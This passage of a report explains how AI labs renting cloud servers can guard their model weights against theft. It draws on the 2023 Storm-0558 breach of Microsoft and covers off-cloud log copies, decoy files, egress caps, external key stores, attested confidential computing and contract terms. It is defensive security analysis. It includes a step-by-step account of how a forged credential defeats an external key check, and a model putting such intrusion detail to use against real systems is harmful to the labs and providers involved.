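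A fuller technical account followed on 27 July. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, considers the first notice appropriately cautious and attributes the later changes to new evidence. He adds that finding no bulk extraction in the reviewed logs does not prove that nothing was taken. The July notice compares well with Microsoft's September 2023 post because Hugging Face told customers what it had not yet established. The small lab would still have waited eleven days for the fuller account, far longer than it takes to copy a model.

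### Where the comparison with email fails

Labs have some advantages over the victims of 2023. The State Department had to watch the mail of more than 77,000 network users, who read it on phones and computers and keep adopting new programs. The lab in the example has 200 secret files that only one account needs to read. Its analysts could list the permitted programs and addresses much more easily than the department could, and should get fewer false alarms.

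A working lab also has copies of its model outside the official 200 files. During training, developers save the unfinished model at intervals so they can resume after a fault. A lab that saved a copy every three hours for 90 days and deleted none would have 720 copies, and the last few would be nearly as valuable as the finished model. Researchers may make more copies for experiments. A log that covered only the official files would miss the theft of any of these copies.

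The largest labs also have far more bargaining power than an ordinary tenant. Converge Digest describes Anthropic as a long-term anchor tenant for Amazon's AI infrastructure. In announcing their expanded agreement, Anthropic said Amazon was investing $5 billion in it and might invest up to $20 billion more. Amazon has good reason to protect the lab's weights, because they are its most valuable property and an investor would lose money if someone stole them. A customer of that size might also negotiate a contractual right to logs and quick warnings, much as the Defense Department obtained records of Microsoft's escorts by changing its rules.

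However, labs may not be free to leave a provider that refuses their requests. OpenAI's shortage of processors in 2025 shows how much a lab can depend on the capacity it has. A provider that has invested in a lab also has a reason not to disclose a failure, since it could lose money if the disclosure damaged confidence in the lab. Even the strongest customer cannot obtain records that do not exist. Microsoft had no logs of the theft of its signing key, so no contract could have given the State Department a copy.

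Of the labs' advantages, their engineers probably have the narrowest effect. A lab has many people who could write an alert like Big Yellow Taxi, and it can pay for the logs the alert needs. These engineers could help most against a forged identity at the storage interface, and somewhat against misuse of the key service. They could do little about someone reading memory from beneath a virtual machine, because the evidence would be on the provider's side, as the evidence of forgery was in 2023.

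The most important difference puts the labs at a disadvantage. New email keeps arriving, so an intruder who wants next week's messages has to keep access until then. Microsoft could not recover the 60,000 emails taken from the State Department, but disabling the stolen key protected later messages. Storm-0558 also kept coming back, which gave the department's analysts several alerts to compare.

A thief who wants a model's weights needs to succeed only once, because the lab can't make the stolen copy less useful by replacing every key and repairing every flaw afterward. The copy will lose value as better models appear, and the thief needs suitable computers to run it, but the lab controls neither. The lab may also get only one chance to notice the theft. An alert the next morning would let the lab identify which model it had lost, and might give it time to warn others before the thief used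 the model.

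## How an AI lab can rely less on its provider's account

A lab that rents its computers can keep its own evidence of who read its model weights and make stolen copies unreadable. Contracts can cover some of the remaining risks. No customer could have stopped Storm-0558 from obtaining Microsoft's key, so the test for each measure is how well it would work against an intruder whom the provider has already accepted as a genuine user.

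The examples use the same lab as before, which stores one terabyte of weights in 200 files. Each morning, 2,000 rented servers load the weights through the account "loader". The intruder has forged loader's credential.

### A copy of the log outside the cloud

Once the lab has turned on the log of file reads, it can send a copy of the log to storage run by another company. An intruder posing as an administrator could turn off or delete the original. If the account that delivers the copies can add records but not delete them, the earlier records survive, and the lab can set an alarm to go off when new ones stop arriving.

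US government agencies must keep Microsoft audit logs searchable for 12 months and then hold them in cheaper storage for another 18. CISA and the FBI say an agency can do this by moving the logs out of the cloud or by keeping them there longer. Only moving them out helps if the provider's own systems have failed.

The lab in the example generates 7.5 billion records a month if its servers fetch the files in 8-megabyte pieces. At one kilobyte each, that is 7.5 terabytes. If moving a gigabyte out of the cloud costs 9 cents and storing it costs 2 cents a month, the lab would pay $675 a month for the transfers and, once it had accumulated 30 months of records, $4,500 a month for storage.

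An outside copy would not have helped the Commerce Department in 2023, because Microsoft had not collected the records. It also would not have filled the gaps of September 2024, when Microsoft failed to write some of its customers' logs.

### Knowing who normally reads the weights

The State Department's alert flagged unfamiliar applications. The lab can write stricter rules because its servers all behave alike. It could flag any reader other than loader, and any request in loader's name from an address that doesn't belong to one of its 2,000 servers. It could also track how much each server reads. Each reads one terabyte every morning, so a server that reads two either has restarted or is copying the data for someone else.

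A thief using the forged credential from elsewhere would trigger the address rule with the first request. Renting a server in the same region, as Storm-0558 sometimes did, would not help the thief, because the lab knows its own exact addresses. An intruder who had taken over one of the lab's servers would be harder to catch, and could copy the weights from that server's memory without reading any files.

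Someone also has to respond to the alert. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, and about five allowing for holidays and illness. A small lab could instead let software block access automatically and accept occasional false alarms.

### Decoy files and credentials

The lab could add a 201st file, labelled as a newer model, that no program has a reason to open. Because the file is normally never read, a single read would justify an alarm, even during the morning load. Backup software and virus scanners would have to skip it. Similarly, a decoy credential is a password or key that gives access to nothing and raises an alarm when someone tries it.

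A decoy mailbox for an invented official would probably not have caught Storm-0558, because the group chose its targets carefully. A decoy message in a real official's mailbox would have had a better chance, since the group's scripts downloaded mail in bulk. But the official's own phone would have downloaded the message too, so a download alone would not have revealed an intruder, and only tenants with the premium log would have had a record of either download.

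A password planted in that message would have avoided both problems. Only someone who had read the mail would know the password, and if it appeared to open a server that the department ran itself, the department could have detected any attempt to use it without Microsoft's logs. But the group might never have tried it, because an espionage group that is already getting the mail it wants has little reason to take further risks.

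A thief who knows the names of the 200 genuine files can avoid the decoy file. In 2021, Storm-0558 searched Microsoft's internal documents for information about identity systems, so a lab should not mention its decoys in shared documentation.

### Records of the provider's own access

Google and Microsoft let customers track or approve access by the provider's staff. Amazon relies mainly on designs meant to make such access impossible.

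| Provider | What the customer gets | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Google (Access Transparency) | A record of what Google staff did with the customer's data, when and why, with each person's location, employer and job category | Access the law forbids Google to disclose; staff whom the customer gave access itself; Google's standard automated systems |
| Microsoft (Customer Lockbox) | A request to approve or reject before an engineer opens the data, which expires after four days | Emergencies, including security investigations; accidental exposure during repairs; legal demands |
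| Amazon | A record of what support roles do and of actions that services take on the customer's behalf | Other staff activity, which Amazon records and monitors itself |

These descriptions come from Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Transparency* and *Access Transparency exclusions*, and from Microsoft and AWS documentation. Google also sells Access Approval, which lets a customer refuse a request in advance.

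None of these records would have exposed Storm-0558, which posed as the customers' own users. They would be more useful if an intruder took over an engineer's account at the provider, as the group did at Microsoft in 2021. Google's record might show that someone in an unexpected job had accessed the weights when the lab had no open support case, and the lab could then ask why.

Under the Lockbox rules, Microsoft's engineers may open a customer's data without asking if they urgently need to investigate a security incident. Waiting up to four days for an answer could make the damage worse, but this exception means the customer can lose control over access just when the provider's systems are least trustworthy. The person who approves requests also signs in through Microsoft's identity system, so an intruder who could act as the lab's administrator, as the Entra ID flaw of 2025 allowed, could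 presumably approve a request too.

Google exempts its automated systems from the customer's log because it checks that their code has passed a security and privacy review by several people. An intruder who got altered code through that review would leave no entry in the log. Google Cloud's *Supported services* says that staff access to data in its AI agent platform "isn't always logged", which could affect a lab that sells or runs models there.

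Amazon makes a stronger claim about Nitro, the system its rented servers run on. AWS says that Nitro gives nobody at the company a way to log in to the host machine or read a customer's memory. AWS reports that the security consultancy NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine these claims. AWS (2026) has also written the limits on staff access into its service terms. An outside review is better evidence than a provider's word, but this one covered only the design. Microsoft's design was also meant to stop consumer keys from opening organisations' mailboxes, and the 2023 breach happened because its mail service did not carry out the check.

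### Limits on outgoing data

The servers that run a model mostly send out text, which takes up little space. Ten million answers a day at two kilobytes each come to 20 gigabytes. If the lab capped outgoing data at 30 gigabytes a day, a thief who used all the spare capacity would need 100 days to send out one terabyte, instead of 2.2 hours over an unrestricted one-gigabit connection. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, lists restricted input and output channels among the elements of confidential computing.

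Someone with a forged credential for loader would bypass a cap on those servers by fetching the weights straight from the storage service. The lab would therefore also need the storage service to check every request and deliver the weights only to the lab's private network. A forger skips the sign-in, so a rule that the identity system applied only at sign-in would fail.

Checking every request against a short list of allowed IP addresses could have blocked Storm-0558's proxy servers. The State Department could hardly have used such a list for its mail, because officials read mail on phones while they travel, but a lab whose weights never need to leave a few data centres can easily use one to protect them. However, the provider's software enforces the list, so a second flaw in that software could let an attacker bypass it. Someone who copied memory from beneath the virtual machine could also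 send the data out over the provider's network, where the lab's limits do not apply.

### Why external keys can fail against a forged identity

A lab can keep its master key in a device outside the provider's cloud. Amazon Web Services (AWS) calls this an external key store. To decrypt a file, AWS's key service sends a request to a proxy, a program run by the lab, which passes it to the lab's device. According to AWS, each request identifies the requester and the key needed. The lab can apply its own rules before answering.

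This sounds like an independent check, but a forged identity could pass it as follows:

1. The intruder asks the storage service for a file, using loader's forged credential.
2. The storage service accepts the credential and asks Amazon's key service to unlock the file for loader.
3. The key service asks the lab's device to unlock the file's data key, and names loader as the requester.
4. The device finds that loader has permission and unlocks the data key.
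5. The storage service decrypts the file and delivers it to the intruder.

The lab's device can confirm that the request came from Amazon's key service, but it relies on Amazon to identify who made the original request. If Amazon's identity system is wrong about loader, the device will be wrong too. Google Cloud's Key Access Justifications has a similar limit, because Google itself supplies the reason given for each request to use an external key.

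External keys would not have protected the Commerce Department either. A mail service has to decrypt messages to display them, so it would have requested the key for an intruder with a forged token just as it would for the real user.

Still, the device keeps a separate record of requests, which AWS lists among the reasons to use an external key store. It can also apply rules that do not depend on the requester's name, such as refusing all requests outside the morning load. The lab can turn off the proxy to stop new requests to unlock files, but it cannot recall data keys that the device has already unlocked.

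Under this arrangement, AWS makes the customer responsible for the speed, reliability and full cost of the external key system. A lab that lost its master key would lose access to its encrypted weights, and if the device failed during the morning load, 2,000 servers would sit idle. Thales' *AWS External Key Store Resources* recommends a round trip of at most 35 milliseconds between Amazon and Thales' key service. At that speed, a server that requested one key per file, one after another, would take an extra seven seconds to load its 200 files. If it requested a key for each of 125,000 pieces, the delay would be 73 minutes, so the lab would have to reuse keys or send many requests at once. AWS advises customers to use external keys only where they need them.

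The lab can avoid the weakness by encrypting the files before it uploads them and giving the key directly to its own servers. The storage service then never handles readable weights, and an attacker with the forged credential gets only a terabyte of encrypted data. But the lab still has to decide which servers should get the key. If it relies on the provider's identity system for that, an attacker could use a forged credential to get the key too.

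### Releasing the key only to approved software

Confidential computing also lets the lab rely less on its provider's account. The server's processor sets aside a protected area of memory, keeps it encrypted, and decrypts data only to compute on them. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, the data should stay confidential even if an intruder controls the operating system. The processor can also prove what software is running in the protected area, which is called attestation.

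The processor computes a digital fingerprint of the software and signs it with the chip's secret key. The lab's key server checks the signature against the chip maker's records and compares the fingerprint with its list of approved programs. If both checks pass, it sends the key for the weights in a form that only the protected area can open. The key server does not need to verify whether the request comes from the loader.

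Someone with loader's forged credential could download the encrypted files but could not get the key by giving loader's name. If the intruder rented a suitable server and ran the lab's approved program on it, the key server could release the key. But a properly written program would use the weights to answer questions and never hand them over. The same protection would hinder someone trying to read the server's memory from outside.

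This design moves much of the trust from the provider to the chip maker. An intruder who obtained a chip's signing key could falsely claim to be running approved software, much as Storm-0558 used Microsoft's key to impersonate other people. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from protected areas, for instance by measuring side effects of a computation or attaching equipment to a machine's memory. Chip makers fix many of these weaknesses, but physical attacks are particularly hard to rule out in a rented data centre, where the lab does not control who can touch the machines.

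The lab also still has to trust its provider to some extent. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes the main cloud products as collaborations between hardware vendors and cloud operators. Amazon can be both. AWS lets customers verify a server's software and manage keys with its own Nitro components, so a lab that relies on them is still trusting Amazon's hardware.

The lab's own developers also become a more attractive target. If an intruder altered a program before the lab approved it, the key server would release the key to the altered version. In a whitepaper on confidential inference (running a model in a protected environment), Anthropic therefore includes in its design the environment where developers build the software and the procedure for delivering the model. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* suggests server images that shut out even the customer's staff.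 That would limit the damage from a compromised engineer's account but make faults harder to diagnose because, for example, the software must not write its memory to a crash dump that leaves the protected area.

Irregular, the security company that published the whitepaper with Anthropic, calls confidential computing a promising part of a system for protecting weights. It refers to a RAND report that defines five security levels, the top two of which are meant to resist highly sophisticated attackers, including states. *AI Security Priorities* ranks confidential computing fourth in importance on its agenda and says the technology must protect weights in the memory of AI chips, because securing only the main processor is not enough.

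Confidential computing has been difficult to use with large models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2025 test of DeepSeek models in which graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, performed on average 12 times as well as ordinary processors. But most confidential computing relied on ordinary processors, and a companion study found that data travelled unencrypted between the two kinds of chip. Nvidia now offers a third generation of confidential computing on its own GPUs, and in *Confidential AI Solutions* it promises up to 98% of the usual performance.

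Even a 2% loss is expensive for the largest labs. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). If confidential computing slowed all of that capacity by 2%, the loss would cost $25 million a month, thousands of times the cost of exporting the logs in the example. Since "up to 98%" is a best case, the real loss could be larger. The protection might still be worth the money for a lab whose main asset is a single model.

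A lab may not be able to protect every copy of its model weights. The newsletter article *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by elsiejang1, reports that Google's own AI chips do not yet support confidential computing. Anthropic trains and runs models on those chips as well as on Amazon's and Nvidia's, and the weights are only as safe as the least secure place that holds them. *CloakLM* (2026) considers models in use more exposed than models in training, because labs serve them from many rented and shared machines and leave the same weights there for a long time. A lab that cannot protect everything might start with the machines that serve its models.

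Confidential computing also does not protect against people extracting a model's abilities by asking it questions. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, acknowledges that a lab cannot fully prevent this.

### What a contract can add

A lab can also write some of its demands into the contract. In July 2023, the day after Microsoft disclosed the breach, CISA and the FBI advised customers to review their contracts with cloud providers and include the first four terms in the table. The last two terms address problems that the Cyber Safety Review Board later described.

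| Term | What it might have changed in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Security controls the customer considers appropriate | A customer could have demanded regular key replacement, if it had thought to ask. |
| Monitoring and logging of systems the provider manages for the customer | The Commerce Department could have had a record of access to its mail from 6 June. |
| Monitoring of the provider's own presence and connections to the customer's network | Little, because the group posed as the customers' users |
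| Notice of confirmed or suspected activity | Some victims might have heard sooner. |
| Access to past logs | The Commerce Department could have insisted on Microsoft's internal logs, but not on records that Microsoft had never collected. |
| Prompt correction of false statements | Customers might not have relied on the crash-dump account for six months. |

How early a notice clause warns a customer depends heavily on when the notice period starts. Microsoft's *Azure for secure worldwide public sector cloud adoption* commits Microsoft to telling customers about a breach of their data within 72 hours of declaring an incident, and Microsoft decides when to declare one. If it had done so on 27 June 2023, when it gave the breach its highest urgency rating, the deadline would have been 30 June. Microsoft told the Commerce Department on 23 June, so this commitment would not have produced an earlier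 warning. A clause that covers suspected activity, as CISA and the FBI advised, would start the notice period earlier.

In 2025 CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, disclosed two partly redacted contracts that show what terms large AI developers have obtained. The *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI lets CoreWeave access OpenAI's data only to comply with the law or an official demand, and requires written notice beforehand. It also requires CoreWeave to monitor its own systems for break-ins and suspicious activity. OpenAI can ask for stricter security than the agreed standard, but CoreWeave treats this as a request for a new feature, priced at cost plus a margin.

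The contract also lets OpenAI test the security of CoreWeave's systems, which few cloud customers can do. OpenAI must give CoreWeave the results and generally keep them confidential. Such tests might well find a flaw like the one in Entra ID, which an outsider discovered using a token from his own tenant. They would probably have missed the 2023 flaw, because a tester without the stolen key could not have made the kind of token that exposed it.

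If something goes wrong, CoreWeave is mainly responsible for investigating its own systems and OpenAI for investigating what it runs on them. OpenAI is also responsible for securing its data unless CoreWeave caused the incident by breaching the agreed standards. OpenAI therefore remains responsible if CoreWeave met those standards but a serious flaw in its systems still caused the incident.

Meta's contract with CoreWeave is stricter about notice. The *Master Services Agreement* requires CoreWeave to report a security incident immediately, and no later than a deadline that the public version omits. The first report must describe the incident, the resources it affected and CoreWeave's response. If CoreWeave doesn't have all of this information yet, it must send what it has and add the rest as it learns more. Such a duty would have been useful to Microsoft's customers in 2023. Adding new facts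 is not quite the same as retracting an earlier mistake, though, so a lab could ask its provider to commit to both.

CoreWeave also needs Meta's written approval before it tells anyone else about such an incident, unless the law requires it to. The Commerce Department might have welcomed a clause like that. According to the Board, Microsoft named the department as a victim in July 2023 without warning it first. But the clause could also delay a warning to other customers, such as a smaller lab attacked through the same flaw used against Meta.

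A lab can threaten to leave if the provider refuses its terms. Willison (2026), quoting SpaceX's filing, notes that either side can end the agreement between Anthropic and SpaceX with 90 days' notice. That gives Anthropic some leverage, but SpaceX has the same right, and a lab that needs the computers may be reluctant to risk losing them.

### What only the provider can see

These measures give a lab a better view of its own files, but in 2023 only Microsoft could look across all its customers and identify most of the victims.

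Suppose an intruder reads one file from each of 40 labs that use the same provider. Each lab finds one odd entry in its log and might reasonably dismiss it, while the provider can find the same unfamiliar address in all 40. The provider may also know things about the intruder from elsewhere that a lab couldn't learn from any logs it bought. For example, Microsoft told the Board that an earlier disruption of Storm-0558's network had forced the group onto simpler servers, which were easier to identify once Microsoft started looking.

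The provider can also fix a flaw for all its customers at once. The State Department could not have revoked Microsoft's key, however many decoys or exported logs it had. Many labs would also run a key server or round-the-clock monitoring less reliably than Amazon or Google does, so taking over these jobs could create new failures.

Some protections against the provider also make it harder for the provider to help. If a lab encrypts its servers' memory, the provider's security team cannot search that memory for an intruder's tools, so the lab has to do it. The lab should agree with the provider in advance on how to share suspicious addresses and program fingerprints, so that the provider can look for them among its other customers.
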